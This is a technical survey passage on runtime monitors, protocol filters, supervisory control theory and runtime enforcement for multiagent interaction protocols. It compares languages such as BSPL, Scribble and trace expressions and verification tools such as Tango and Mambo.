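van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023), in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, deal with more than two parties and assume very little about how each one works inside. Their main example has a server, a client and an authorisation service. The server tells the client either to log in or to quit. If the client is to log in, it sends a password to the authorisation service, which tells the server whether the password was correct, and the protocol repeats.

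Standard projection fails on this protocol because the authorisation service should expect a password after "log in" but not after "quit", and neither message goes to the service. Van den Heuvel and colleagues solve this by having the monitors send extra messages, called dependencies. Once the server has made its choice, the server's monitor and the client's monitor each report it to the authorisation service. If the two reports differ, the service's monitor signals an error.

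They prove two properties of these monitors:

- **Soundness** means that if every component, together with its monitor, correctly plays its role, the whole network follows the global protocol. This differs from soundness in the STMonitor paper, which concerns false alarms.
- **Transparency** means that a correct component behaves the same with its monitor as without it, provided that the messages it receives follow the protocol. The comparison ignores the dependency messages.

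Transparency matters for filters too, since a filter should not interfere with an agent that follows the protocol. The soundness result is weaker than a filter needs because it assumes that the components behave correctly. If a component misbehaves, its monitor replaces it with an error signal, which spreads to the rest of the network. The monitors by Bocchi and colleagues provide a guarantee closer to Kiko's compliance theorem. They suppress invalid messages, so a monitored component does not misbehave, whatever its program does.

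### Global protocols that agents cannot follow locally

No agent sees the whole run that a global protocol describes. A protocol is realisable if agents that follow only their own projections together produce exactly the runs it describes. The Purchase protocol is realisable, but many protocols that look reasonable are not.

Part of the difficulty is that "before" is ambiguous when messages take time to arrive. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who has booked an apartment and then finds a better one. The booking platform requires her to cancel the old reservation before making a new one. She sends the cancellation first, but the new reservation reaches its owner before the cancellation reaches the old owner, and the platform charges her for a night.

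Ferrando and colleagues distinguish four readings of "the first message comes before the second", depending on whether the rule concerns when each message is sent or when it is received. They list seven models of communication, ranging from synchronous exchange, where sending and receiving happen together, to delivery in any order. Whether agents can carry out a protocol depends on both the reading and the model.

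Chopra and colleagues use a protocol called Flexible Purchase to test how languages handle messages with no fixed order. A buyer sends a request for an item. The buyer may then pay at any time, and the seller may ship as soon as the request arrives. Either can happen first, or the payment and the shipment notice can cross in transit.

Two of the tested languages, Trace-C and Trace-F, use trace expressions, a notation first devised for monitors that observe running agents. A designer can leave Payment and Shipment unordered by stating that they may interleave. In Trace-C, one of the parties then has to choose between two sequences, Payment then Shipment or Shipment then Payment.

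Suppose the choice belongs to the buyer. If the buyer pays first, the seller can tell from the payment which sequence they are following. If the buyer waits for the shipment, the seller receives no message and also waits, because its local protocol leaves the choice to the buyer. Both then wait indefinitely. Giving the choice to the seller creates the same problem in reverse. This problem is called a nonlocal choice, and Trace-C, Trace-F and Scribble reject the protocol as unrealisable because of it.

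HAPN, a graphical language of nested state machines, assumes synchronous communication. It allows the run where payment comes first and the run where shipment comes first, but not the run where they cross. BSPL allows all three:

```
Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item]
Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out shipped]
Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

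Each party needs only the ID and the item. Neither message sets a parameter that the other needs or sets, so no one has to choose an order.

The other languages fail because of how they treat choice, not because state machines cannot handle crossing messages. After the request, a buyer's machine could have one transition for sending Payment and another for receiving Shipment, and allow the remaining event after either. Chopra and colleagues note that some research versions of Scribble have an operator for running parts of a protocol in parallel, but based on Trace-C, they suspect that it would lead to the same nonlocal choice.

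Neykova's benchmarks are evidence against this. One series uses protocols built from two parallel messages, one from server to client and one from client to server. Flexible Purchase has the same pattern, apart from its initial request. The monitor handles each parallel part with its own nested machine, which avoids building one large machine covering every possible interleaving.

### Monitors that stamp messages

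In *Flexible and Reliable Messaging using Runtime Monitoring*, Hallé and Villemaire propose another way to run two-party protocols that projection would rule out. Each party has a monitor-based messenger that tracks the global protocol as a state machine. The messenger adds a token to each outgoing message to identify the state reached by sending it, and the receiving messenger compares the token with its own state.

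In their main example, either A or B may start the exchange:

| Who starts | Permitted sequence | States |
|---|---|---|
| A | A sends *a*, then A sends *b* | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | B sends *b*, then A sends *a*, then B sends *c* | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

If A and B both start a conversation at once, their messages *a* and *b* cross. Without tokens, B mistakes *a* for the reply to its own message and sends *c*. With tokens, A's message arrives marked with state 2 while B is in state 3. The machine has no path between these states, so both messengers can detect that the parties have diverged, and B does not send *c*.

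Hallé and Villemaire prove that their messengers can realise every protocol that is realisable over perfect first-in-first-out (FIFO) channels, as well as some that are not, including this one. However, the tokens do not prevent the initial collision, in which each party sends its opening message before learning of the other's. In this version of the system, the conversation cannot continue after a collision. Hallé and Villemaire argue that nothing better is possible without a central coordinator.

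A second version can recover from some collisions. Its tokens contain the sender's whole sequence of states, and the receiving messenger works out whether the two parties can still reach a common state by processing the messages they have yet to handle. It delivers the message if they can, reports a failure if they never can, and holds the message if it cannot yet tell. In Flexible Purchase, paying and then shipping leads to the same result as shipping and then paying, so these messengers should be able to deliver the crossing messages.

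The same method lets a messenger deliver some messages in a different order from the one in which they were sent. Hallé and Villemaire compared it with a messenger that always restores the original order, giving both the same shuffled messages. Allowing other orders cut the average wait from 1.42 to 0.69 time steps per message in one test protocol, but only from 0.42 to 0.38 in the other, which left little freedom in the order of messages. One protocol was for online trading and the other for configuring network devices, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which had the larger gain.

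### A payment that arrives before the acceptance

FIFO channels help when order matters between two messages on the same channel. If a buyer sends a seller "I want this" and then "I will pay this much", a FIFO channel delivers them in that order. Trace-C and Scribble rely on this guarantee.

It is not enough for Indirect Payment, the earlier example in which a buyer accepts an offer and tells a bank to pay. In that example, the bank's transfer travels on a separate channel and reaches the seller before the acceptance. The seller's local protocol is to send Offer, receive Accept from the buyer, and then receive Transfer from the bank. If Transfer arrives first, the seller's machine is still waiting for Accept and has no transition for Transfer.

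Trace-C and Trace-F reject the protocol for this reason. Scribble accepts it by making the seller read from one channel at a time. The seller does not read from the bank's channel until Accept arrives from the buyer, so Transfer stays there even if it arrived first. Chopra and colleagues object that this stops the seller from acting on a payment that has already arrived. A BSPL protocol restricts only sending, so the seller can receive the two messages in either order. The bank still cannot send Transfer before it knows of the buyer's instruction, and the buyer cannot send that instruction before accepting.

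| Language | Flexible Purchase | Indirect Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Scribble | Rejected | Accepted, but the seller must read Accept first |
| Trace-C | Rejected | Rejected |
| Trace-F | Rejected | Rejected |
| HAPN | Accepted, but messages cannot cross | Not tested, because HAPN assumes synchronous communication |
| BSPL | Accepted | Accepted |

A network with a stronger ordering guarantee would solve the problem. Under causal delivery, one of the models that Ferrando and colleagues list, an agent never receives a message before another that causally preceded it. The buyer's acceptance comes before the instruction that leads to the transfer, so the seller would always receive Accept before the transfer. But the infrastructure would have to track causal relationships across all the agents, including the bank. Causal delivery would also delay the transfer, as Scribble does, even for a seller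 who would prefer to see it at once.

### Who evaluated the languages

The 2020 evaluation rates the languages on seven criteria, including support for concurrent messages, consistent information and unordered delivery. BSPL fully meets all seven. Scribble, Trace-C and Trace-F fully meet only the criterion for asynchronous communication, and HAPN fully meets none.

Singh, one of the three evaluators, created BSPL, and the other two have worked with him on its extensions and tools. The criteria also follow from the view of multiagent systems BSPL was designed to support, in which agents share no state and need no ordering guarantees. The individual results are easier to trust than the overall score, because anyone can check the short example protocols. The evaluators ran the Scribble, Trace-F and BSPL versions of these protocols through each language's own tools and consulted developers of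 Scribble and Trace-F.

Chopra and colleagues also describe two evaluations that favour other languages. Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham, who designed HAPN, compared protocol languages in 2018 on criteria such as precision, simplicity and graphical representation. After writing protocols in BSPL, they called it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". They also noted that HAPN, unlike basic BSPL, lets several agents play the same role. A later extension of BSPL allows this too. Their user study tested how easily people could read, understand and write protocols, but it covered HAPN and two other graphical notations, not BSPL.

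Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, who work on trace expressions, also compared approaches in 2018, for monitoring patients remotely. They gave more weight to tools, such as programming environments, testing and code generation. Trace expressions supported self-adaptive systems better than HAPN and BSPL did, and BSPL was the only one of the three without a dedicated programming environment. BSPL has since gained more tools, including Kiko and the Tango verifier, which Chopra and colleagues present in their 2025 toolsuite paper.

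The 2020 evaluation does not assess tools or ease of use. It says that Scribble and the trace languages would probably do better in a comparison of what designers can verify about protocols and individual agents. These languages were developed mainly for verification and draw on a large body of programming-language theory. Scribble has also been implemented in widely used languages such as Java and Python.

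## The filter as a supervisor in control theory

A filter leaves the choice of message to the reasoner and blocks only what the protocol forbids. Control theorists have studied components of this kind since the 1980s and call them supervisors. Chopra and colleagues mention the connection in one sentence of their 2020 paper, describing the filter as "a form of generic protocol-based control on the reasoner" and citing two papers on supervising agents, but they do not develop the idea. Supervisory control theory is useful here because it shows when a component can safely check each event on its own and when it has to look ahead.

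### Plants, specifications and supervisors

A discrete event system changes only when an event occurs, and events may occur at irregular and unpredictable times. Ramadge and Wonham's survey of the field, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives computer operating systems as one example. Control theorists use the word "plant" for the system they want to control. Ramadge and Wonham's founding paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, treats the plant as the generator of a formal language, which is a set of event sequences, each of them a possible run of the plant.

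Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016), in *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, explain the theory with an industrial machine that can break down while it is running:

| Event | Before | After | Can the user prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | running | yes |
| operate | running | running | yes |
| off | running | off | yes |
| break | running | broken | **no** |
| repair | broken | running | yes |
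| dismantle | broken | dismantled | yes |

The events that the user can prevent are controllable, and `break` is uncontrollable. A run counts as complete when it leaves the machine off.

A specification is the set of runs the designer wants to allow. A supervisor observes the events so far and decides which events may come next. It can disable controllable events but must leave every uncontrollable event enabled.

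Some specifications are therefore impossible to enforce. Let L(G) be the set of runs that the plant G can generate, including unfinished ones, and let K be the specification. Let pre(K) contain every run in K and every beginning of such a run, and let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

pre(K)Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ pre(K)

If the plant could produce an uncontrollable event after a permitted beginning of a run, that beginning followed by the event must also be permitted. Otherwise, the plant can leave the specification through an event that no supervisor can stop.

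"The machine never breaks down" is not controllable, because `break` can follow `on`, but "Nobody ever dismantles the machine" is, because the supervisor can disable `dismantle` whenever the machine is broken. A central theorem states that a supervisor can produce exactly the runs in K if and only if K is controllable, provided that K is not empty and contains every beginning of its runs.

If a specification is not controllable, the supervisor has to enforce something stricter. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the problem to finding the largest controllable language within the legal one. There is always a single largest one, because the union of controllable specifications is also controllable. Any beginning of a run in the union is also the beginning of a run in one of the original specifications, which already allows the uncontrollable events that could follow. A supervisor that enforces the largest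 controllable specification is maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids no more than it must. For the rule that the machine never breaks down, even this supervisor never lets the user switch the machine on.

A supervisor can also obey its specification and still leave the plant unable to complete a run. Felli and colleagues consider a rule that the user must dismantle the machine when it breaks after a fixed number of repairs. A supervisor can enforce this by disabling `repair` at that point, but a dismantled machine can never return to its off state, so the run can never be complete. A supervisor is nonblocking if every run it allows can be extended to a complete one, so this one is not. It would be nonblocking if the designer counted a dismantled machine as a finished job.

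### Supervising an agent

*On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) applies this theory to agents. In one example, a babysitter wants to keep a child clean. The babysitter can stop the child from going outside, but cannot stop a child who is already outside from getting muddy. The babysitter therefore has to forbid going outside, even though that is harmless in itself.

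They write both the agent's possible behaviour and the supervisor's specification as programs in a version of ConGolog, a language that can leave choices open. ConGolog is based on the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Most work on supervisory control uses finite automata, whereas these programs can handle an unlimited number of objects and states. Whether an action is controllable can also depend on the situation.

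The programs must be situation-determined, which means that the actions performed so far determine what remains of the program. The program "a, then either b or c" qualifies, because the choice between b and c always remains after a. A program that chooses at the start between "a, then b" and "a, then c" does not qualify, because what remains after a depends on which option was chosen. With this restriction, each program corresponds to a set of action sequences, and the definitions from control theory carry over.

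In a longer example, an agent picks up objects, uses each one as often as it likes and then discards it. An object may break during use, and the agent then has to repair it. The specification allows each object to break at most once before the agent discards it. If the supervisor could prevent breakages, it would only have to block the second one. If it cannot prevent them, it has to make the agent discard an object right after repairing it, because any further use could break it again. De Giacomo and colleagues also consider relaxing the specification so that it does not restrict uncontrollable actions. Here that would make supervision useless, since breaking is the only action the specification restricts.

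They define the maximally permissive supervisor as follows. Consider every set of action sequences that meets two conditions:

- Each sequence is a complete run of both the agent's program and the specification.
- The set is controllable with respect to the agent's program.

The maximally permissive supervisor allows the union of all these sets. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this supervisor always exists, is unique and is controllable. They also prove that it allows every complete run that any other controllable specification within the original one allows.

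The union may be infinite, so it is mainly of theoretical interest. For practical use, they define a procedure that makes each decision while the agent is running. It allows a controllable action if the agent's program and the specification both allow it and the specification also allows every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow. It ignores sequences from which the agent could not complete its program. They prove this procedure produces the same complete runs as the maximally permissive supervisor.

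However, the procedure can still get stuck. Suppose an agent may perform either A1, which finishes its task, or A2. After A2 comes either A3, which also finishes the task, or the uncontrollable action U1, which the specification forbids. The procedure blocks A2 because U1 could follow immediately. Now suppose the agent has to perform a controllable action, A4, between A2 and the choice of A3 or U1. The procedure allows A2, since no uncontrollable action comes next. It then has to block A4, which leaves the agent with no allowed action. Before it allows A2, the supervisor therefore has to search ahead for a run that it can complete. De Giacomo and colleagues note that if the number of objects is finite, a program could do this search in advance instead of at run time.

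### An agent that does not know whether P holds

The 2012 account assumes that the agent learns nothing new while it runs. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance remove this assumption in *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*. Their account is meant for agents such as a travel planner, which has to query an airline's web service to find out whether a flight has seats.

Their main example, which Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2016), in *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision*, also use, is an agent that does not know whether some condition P holds. The agent can start with A or B, and P determines what can happen next:

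| First action | Next, if P holds | Next, if P does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| A | C or U | D |
| B | D | C or U |

U is uncontrollable, and the specification forbids it. If P holds, the supervisor should block A and allow B. Otherwise, it should block B and allow A. The 2012 definition gives a different supervisor for each case, so an agent that does not know whether P holds cannot tell which one to use. The online supervisor blocks both A and B.

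If the agent can first check whether P holds, a single supervisor works in both cases. It allows B then D after a positive answer, and A then D after a negative one. The answer enters the agent's history as an outside event, much as an arriving message does in a protocol filter.

Banihashemi and colleagues get this result by changing the definition in two ways. They consider only runs that the agent can carry out given what it knows at each step, and they treat an action as uncontrollable unless the agent knows that it is controllable. They prove that the online maximally permissive supervisor exists and is unique, controllable and nonblocking. As in the earlier work, the step-by-step version can get stuck, so they add a lookahead search to prevent this. They assume that outside events are mostly sensor reports and requests, and leave adversaries for future work.

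### Reading the filter as a supervisor

These papers do not cover interaction protocols, and Chopra and colleagues do not spell out how the filter fits the theory. The mapping below is therefore an interpretation, not a published result. It uses Bob's agent in the Purchase protocol:

| Control theory | Bob's agent |
|---|---|
| Plant | Bob's reasoner, together with the messages that may reach it |
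| Controllable event | Bob sends a message, such as a Buy |
| Uncontrollable event | A message arrives, such as a Quote |
| Specification | The histories that Purchase allows for Buyer |
| Supervisor | Bob's filter |
| Complete run | An enactment in which ID, item, price and `done` all have values |

In control theory, a supervisor takes the events so far and returns the set of events it enables next. Kiko's filter does almost the same when it computes the enabled forms. The 2020 filter instead accepts or rejects each request, but it lets the same messages through. A form can stand for an unlimited number of events, because Sally may fill in any price on a Quote. The situation calculus can represent this directly, but a finite automaton cannot.

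The word "generic" in the 2020 description distinguishes the filter from most supervisors. Engineers usually design a supervisor for a particular plant, using a model of what that plant can do. The filter has no model of Bob's reasoner, which is private and may change at any time, so it must be able to handle a request for any message at any moment. Its decisions therefore depend only on the protocol and the history, and the same filter works for any reasoner.

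The example with P helps explain why BSPL judges a message by the sender's history. In the extended version of Purchase, Sally can rescind a quote. If the rule were that Bob may not buy once Sally has *sent* a Rescind, he could never rule out that one was on its way, so a supervisor that allowed only safe actions would block every Buy, just as the online supervisor blocks both A and B. Under the actual rule, Bob may buy as long as he has not *received* a Rescind, and his filter can always check this from its own records.

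However, a Buy and a Rescind can now cross in transit, and the protocol's designer has to decide what happens if they do. The same problem arises in Sale, a larger protocol by Chopra, Christie and Singh in *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, when a buyer pays while the seller is rescinding the offer. In their solution, the buyer cannot pay after receiving the Rescind, but a payment already sent still counts.

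### Why the filter can check one message at a time

A supervisor has to take later events into account because a permitted action can lead to an uncontrollable one that breaks the rules. A filter would have the same problem if sending a message could make a later arrival incorrect. The 2020 architecture prevents this with the rule that receiving a message is correct whenever sending it was. In control theory terms, this rule makes the specification controllable.

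The argument is short. Start with any correct history for Bob and add a message that could arrive next. The infrastructure delivers only messages that some agent has sent. If the other agents comply with the protocol, the sender was allowed to send this message, so by the rule its arrival is correct too. The longer history is therefore also one that the protocol allows, which is what the controllability condition requires. (Arrivals from agents that do not comply fall outside the argument.)

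The same reasoning simplifies De Giacomo and colleagues' run-time test. Their supervisor has to check both the action itself and every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow. For a filter, those sequences consist of arrivals. The argument above applies to each arrival in turn, so the second check always succeeds, and the filter only has to check the message that Bob wants to send. The filter is also maximally permissive, because it blocks only messages that the protocol forbids.

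Some order-based languages do not have this property. Chopra and colleagues point out that Indirect Payment breaks the reception rule in Trace-C and Trace-F, because the bank's transfer may arrive before the buyer's acceptance. A supervisor for the seller could prevent this violation only by blocking the seller's offer, so no sale could begin.

In Scribble, the seller must read the acceptance first. Chopra and colleagues depict this as an extra component called the channel selector, which hides every channel except the one on which the agent expects its next message. In control-theoretic terms, the selector lets the agent postpone an event that would otherwise be uncontrollable.

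### A faulty protocol that passes every check

For BSPL, Chopra and colleagues claim the reception rule only for protocols that are safe, meaning that no enactment can give a parameter more than one binding. The faulty purchase protocol that Chopra and colleagues gave to Tango in the toolsuite paper shows what can go wrong without this condition. It is a variant of Flexible Purchase. In the correct version, Shipment sets a parameter called `status` and Payment sets `paid`. In the faulty version, both set `paid`:

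```
parameters out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item]
Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

Suppose Bob plays Buyer and Sally plays Seller, and both have working filters. The following run leads to a contradiction:

| Event | What the filter finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
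| Bob sends Request | Bob knows no ID or item | approved |
| Bob sends Payment | Bob knows the ID and item, but not `paid` | approved |
| Sally receives Request | nothing to check | recorded |
| Sally sends Shipment | Sally knows the ID and item, but not `paid` | approved |

Bob and Sally have now each set `paid`, and their messages are in transit. When Sally's Shipment reaches Bob, it may contradict the value in his own history. If it does, an uncontrollable event has taken Bob outside the specification, even though neither agent has broken a rule. Controllability therefore fails, and checking one message at a time is no longer enough. Kiko's filters would discard the contradictory messages on arrival, but Bob and Sally would still have different values for `paid`.

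Supervisors that looked ahead could prevent the contradiction, but they would also stop the exchange after the Request. Bob's supervisor would block Payment because a Shipment might arrive afterwards, and Sally's would block Shipment because a Payment might arrive. Blocking one of the two messages would be enough, but each supervisor has access only to its own agent's history and cannot determine what the other side will do.

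The faulty protocol also has runs that get stuck without any contradiction. In one, Bob sends the Request and then the Payment, but the Payment reaches Sally first. Once the Request arrives, no messages are in transit. Sally now knows `paid`, so her filter blocks any Shipment, and Bob has no messages left to send for this purchase. The enactment is incomplete because `status` has no value.

The filters approved every message in this run, and sending them in a different order would not have helped. No message in the protocol sets `status`, so no enactment can be complete. A nonblocking supervisor would have to refuse the initial Request, just as the machine could be kept from breaking only by never switching it on. It is better to correct the protocol so that Shipment sets `status` again, which removes both faults.

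### How Tango finds these faults

Tango tests a protocol for safety, as defined above, and for liveness, which means that every enactment can progress to completion. A live protocol remains live even if an agent decides to stop halfway, because liveness concerns only what the agents are able to do. Nonblocking means the same thing in control theory. Liveness assumes that no messages are lost.

The verifier in Singh and Christie's *Tango* builds a tree called a semantic tableau. Each node records what every role knows at one point in an enactment, and each branch is a possible sequence of sending and receiving events. A branch grows when a role sends a message that passes the same test the filter applies, or receives a message that another role has sent. Receiving has no condition on what the receiver knows, and Singh and Christie state that nothing can disable a reception. This matches the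 treatment of arrivals as uncontrollable. Unlike a filter, Tango follows all the roles at once, so it can find conflicts that no single agent could detect in time.

To test liveness, Tango looks for a branch that ends with one of the protocol's public parameters still unknown. To test safety, it looks for a branch in which two different roles send messages that set the same parameter. It can ignore conflicts between messages from the same role, such as Buy and Reject, because the sender's own check prevents that role from sending both. Basic Purchase is therefore safe.

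The difficulty is that even small protocols allow many orders of events. Flexible Purchase has only three messages, but Chopra and colleagues report that it has 40 possible paths, counting unfinished ones. Twelve of these are maximal, which means that no further event can extend them. All 12 contain the same six events in different orders, and the differences have no effect on safety or liveness. Tango therefore reduces them to a single path. Its results for the two versions of the protocol were:

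| Version | Test | Result | Paths checked, including unfinished ones | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Liveness | live | 7 | 1.0 ms |
| Correct | Safety | safe | 7 | 1.0 ms |
| Faulty | Liveness | not live | 5 | 1.3 ms |
| Faulty | Safety | not safe | 7 | 1.8 ms |

For the faulty version, Tango also printed the two runs described above as counterexamples. These runs show a designer which messages conflict and where the exchange gets stuck.

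Tango determines which event orderings it can ignore by checking which events interfere with each other. One event interferes with another if it disables that event or disables something that could lead to it. For example, receiving a cancellation may stop a seller from shipping, so Tango has to explore both orderings. If none of the available events interfere, it explores one ordering and drops the rest. If some do, it groups the events so that none within a group interfere with each other, and starts one branch for each group. Finding the smallest number of groups is computationally hard, so Tango uses a fast approximate method that may produce a few more branches than necessary. Singh and Christie prove that every maximal branch of the full tree has a counterpart in the reduced tree with the same events, though perhaps in a different order, so no outcome is lost.

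The savings are much greater for larger protocols. Singh and Christie compared Tango with an earlier method that explores every order, using the same laptop for both:

| Protocol | Branches, every order | Time | Branches, Tango | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase with cancellation | 490 | 655 ms | 4 | 8 ms |
| NetBill (electronic payment) | 1,246 | 2,688 ms | 8 | 38 ms |
| HL7 Create Lab Order (healthcare) | 17,814 | 70,953 ms | 14 | 76 ms |

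Chopra and colleagues present Mambo, the successor to Tango, in the requirement patterns paper. Mambo stops exploring a path as soon as the answer is clear, and it was faster on average than Tango in all 12 of their safety and liveness tests. The slowest test, which checked the laboratory protocol for safety, took 352 ms with Mambo and 573 ms with Tango. Singh and colleagues use tableaux for Langshaw as well. In Langshaw, designers state directly which actions conflict, and a safety violation is a run in which different agents perform two conflicting actions.

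### Verification instead of lookahead

Tango checks in advance what a supervisor would otherwise have to check at run time. If a protocol is safe, messages from compliant agents cannot contradict an agent's history, so a filter does not have to consider what might arrive after each message it allows. If the protocol is also live, every state that the filters allow can still lead to completion, so a filter does not have to search for a way to finish. One verification covers every agent that uses the protocol, and each filter can then decide from its own agent's history alone.

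The designer must do more work in return. A maximally permissive supervisor accepts any specification and restricts it until it becomes controllable, whereas Tango only reports that a protocol is faulty. But automatic restriction can produce poor results, as the faulty Flexible Purchase shows, and a designer can often find a better protocol.

Singh and Christie's purchase protocol with cancellation is an example. As in Abrupt Cancel, the buyer may cancel while the seller is shipping. The buyer's cancellation and the seller's shipment set different parameters, so they can cross in transit without contradicting each other. Only the seller can set `outcome`, by acknowledging either the cancellation or the payment. The seller cannot acknowledge a cancellation after shipping, so a cancellation takes effect only if it arrives before the goods go out. Because the seller alone makes the final decision,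 the seller's filter can enforce it. Tango verifies that the protocol is safe and live.

Safety and liveness do not cover everything the parties may want. Mambo lets designers test further requirements, such as a refund if the buyer pays and the goods never arrive. For the Sale protocol, which has 639 possible enactments, it found a run in which the buyer rejects an offer and the seller rescinds the offer after receiving the rejection. Chopra and colleagues point out that a designer could block the rescission once the rejection has arrived, but that the two messages could still cross in transit. They suggest leaving the protocol as it is, because the buyer has rejected the offer in either case and a stricter protocol would be more complex for no benefit.

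Verification also cannot make up for a reasoner that never requests a valid message. Suppose Bob's reasoner responds to every quote by requesting a Buy at an invented price. The filter refuses each request, so the purchase never completes, even though Purchase is live. A supervisor built from a model of that reasoner could have detected this problem before Bob sent the RFQ, but a generic filter cannot, because it has only the protocol as information about what Bob's reasoner might do.

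## Which rules can be enforced by blocking messages

A filter can block every invalid purchase Bob requests, but it cannot produce a valid one. This limit also applies beyond protocol filters. Research on runtime enforcement covers components that keep a running program within a rule, usually without a model of that program, and has established which rules they can guarantee.

### Halting a program at its first violation

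Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems belong to this class. The mechanism has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

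- Whether the policy allows a run depends on that run alone, not on other runs the program could have had.
- If the policy forbids an unfinished run, it also forbids every continuation of that run.
- If the policy forbids a run, it already forbids some finite beginning of it.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. The term is broader here than in Tango, where a safe protocol is one without conflicting bindings. One example is "Bob never buys before he receives a quote." The rule "Bob eventually answers every quote" is not a safety property, because Bob can always still answer, so there is never a point at which the mechanism should step in.

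The rule "Sally's quotes reveal nothing about her profit margin" can't be enforced by blocking messages, for another reason. Whether a quote reveals the margin depends on what Sally would have quoted if her margin had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. Schneider makes this point about rules on information flow in general. A mechanism can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a confidential file.

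Schneider specifies enforceable policies as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, some of them initial, and transitions that depend on the program's next step. It runs alongside the program. If it has a transition from its current state for the next step, the program proceeds and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the enforcement mechanism terminates the program. The ban on sending after reading needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

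A protocol filter works in much the same way, with the agent's history as its state. Schneider allows an automaton infinitely many states because a decision may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a filter needs this too because its history grows with every message. Basin (2012) gives access rules that depend on past actions as an example of what Schneider's mechanisms can enforce. BSPL's conditions for sending a message also depend on the agent's history.

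If Bob's agent were running ten purchases and requested one invalid Reject, terminating the agent would stop all ten. Schneider considers notifying the program instead, so that it can try a different step. Notification does not make any more policies enforceable, and some policies still require termination. For example, if a program must perform a certain action within 100 steps and keeps attempting something else at the hundredth, the mechanism has to stop it. This situation never arises in BSPL, because sending is optional and an agent whose request has failed can comply by sending nothing.

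### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended Schneider's approach with edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not take. Edit automata can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

For example, Sally's principal may want a delivery notice and an order for a replacement to go out together or not at all. Sending only the notice breaks the rule, but sending the order later repairs the violation, so the rule fails Schneider's second condition. An edit automaton could suppress the notice, wait for Sally's reasoner to request the order, then insert the notice and let the order through. Kiko's emission sets give a similar guarantee, but only when the reasoner requests both messages at once.

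Ligatti, Bauer and Walker also introduced two standards for judging an enforcer, soundness and transparency. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, apply them to monitors that act as a proxy between a program and its environment. Let s be the program, φ the rule, and m[s] the program running under monitor m:

- **Soundness:** m[s] satisfies φ for every program s, provided that φ is satisfiable.
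- **Transparency:** if s already satisfies φ, then m[s] behaves exactly as s does.

Soundness here concerns what the monitor lets through, whereas in the STMonitor paper it concerned false alarms. An enforcer needs both soundness and transparency, since it could achieve the first alone by blocking every message and the second alone by blocking none.

Even together, they allow much unnecessary interference, because transparency protects only programs that never break the rule. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that sometimes answers a request twice before it writes a log entry. One monitor suppresses the extra answer and every later output, including the log entry, but still counts as transparent because it leaves correct servers alone.

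To exclude such monitors, they add a standard called eventual transparency, which requires the monitor to make no further changes if the rest of the program's behaviour satisfies what remains of the rule. A better monitor for the server removes the extra answer and lets the log entry through. Halting the program fails the standard whenever the program would have behaved correctly after its mistake. A protocol filter does better, because a refused message never enters the history and so cannot affect later checks.

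### The rules that suppression can enforce

The 2018 paper states rules in Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion, a logic for describing what a program may do at each point in its execution. The part that Aceto and colleagues show to be enforceable is its safety fragment, sHML. Formulas in this fragment can contain only the following:

| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| true, false | Always holds, never holds |
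| φ ∧ ψ | Both φ and ψ hold |
| [a]φ | After every action that matches a, φ holds |
| max X.φ | φ holds, and wherever X occurs in φ, the whole rule applies again |

Since false never holds, [a]false means that a must not happen. In simplified notation, the rule that Bob may not buy before he receives a quote is, for a single enactment:

max X.( [send Buy]false ∧ [any action except sending Buy or receiving Quote]X )

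One part of the formula forbids sending a Buy, and the other keeps the rule in force after most other actions. Receiving a Quote matches neither part, so the rule then lapses. A monitor for this formula therefore suppresses every Buy until a Quote arrives. Aceto and colleagues give a procedure that derives such a monitor from a formula, and prove that suppression is enough to enforce the formula.

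The fragment omits "or" because, in this logic, the two halves of "φ or ψ" can describe different branches of what the program might do, while a monitor observes only the branch the program takes. Suppose φ is about to fail. If ψ still holds, the program is correct and the monitor should not interfere. If ψ fails on some other branch, the monitor should intervene, but it cannot learn this from the current run. It therefore risks violating transparency if it intervenes and soundness if it does not.

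### Why inputs need different treatment

The 2018 model lets a monitor suppress any action, whichever side starts it. In its main example, a server must not accept a second request before answering the first, and the monitor suppresses the extra one. But the client sends that request, so neither the server nor its monitor controls when it arrives or what it contains.

One remedy is to put another monitor on the client's outputs. That works only for someone with access to the client, and Aceto and colleagues point out that the environment is often inaccessible. Their 2022 paper keeps a single monitor and treats the two directions differently. It also separates what a monitor does from the effect visible from outside:

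| Effect | On the program's outputs | On its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an action | Suppress the output | Close the port, and insert a default input if the program gets stuck |
| Enable an action | Insert an output | Accept the input, but withhold it from the program |
| Adapt an action | Change its content or port | Change its content or port before the program receives it |

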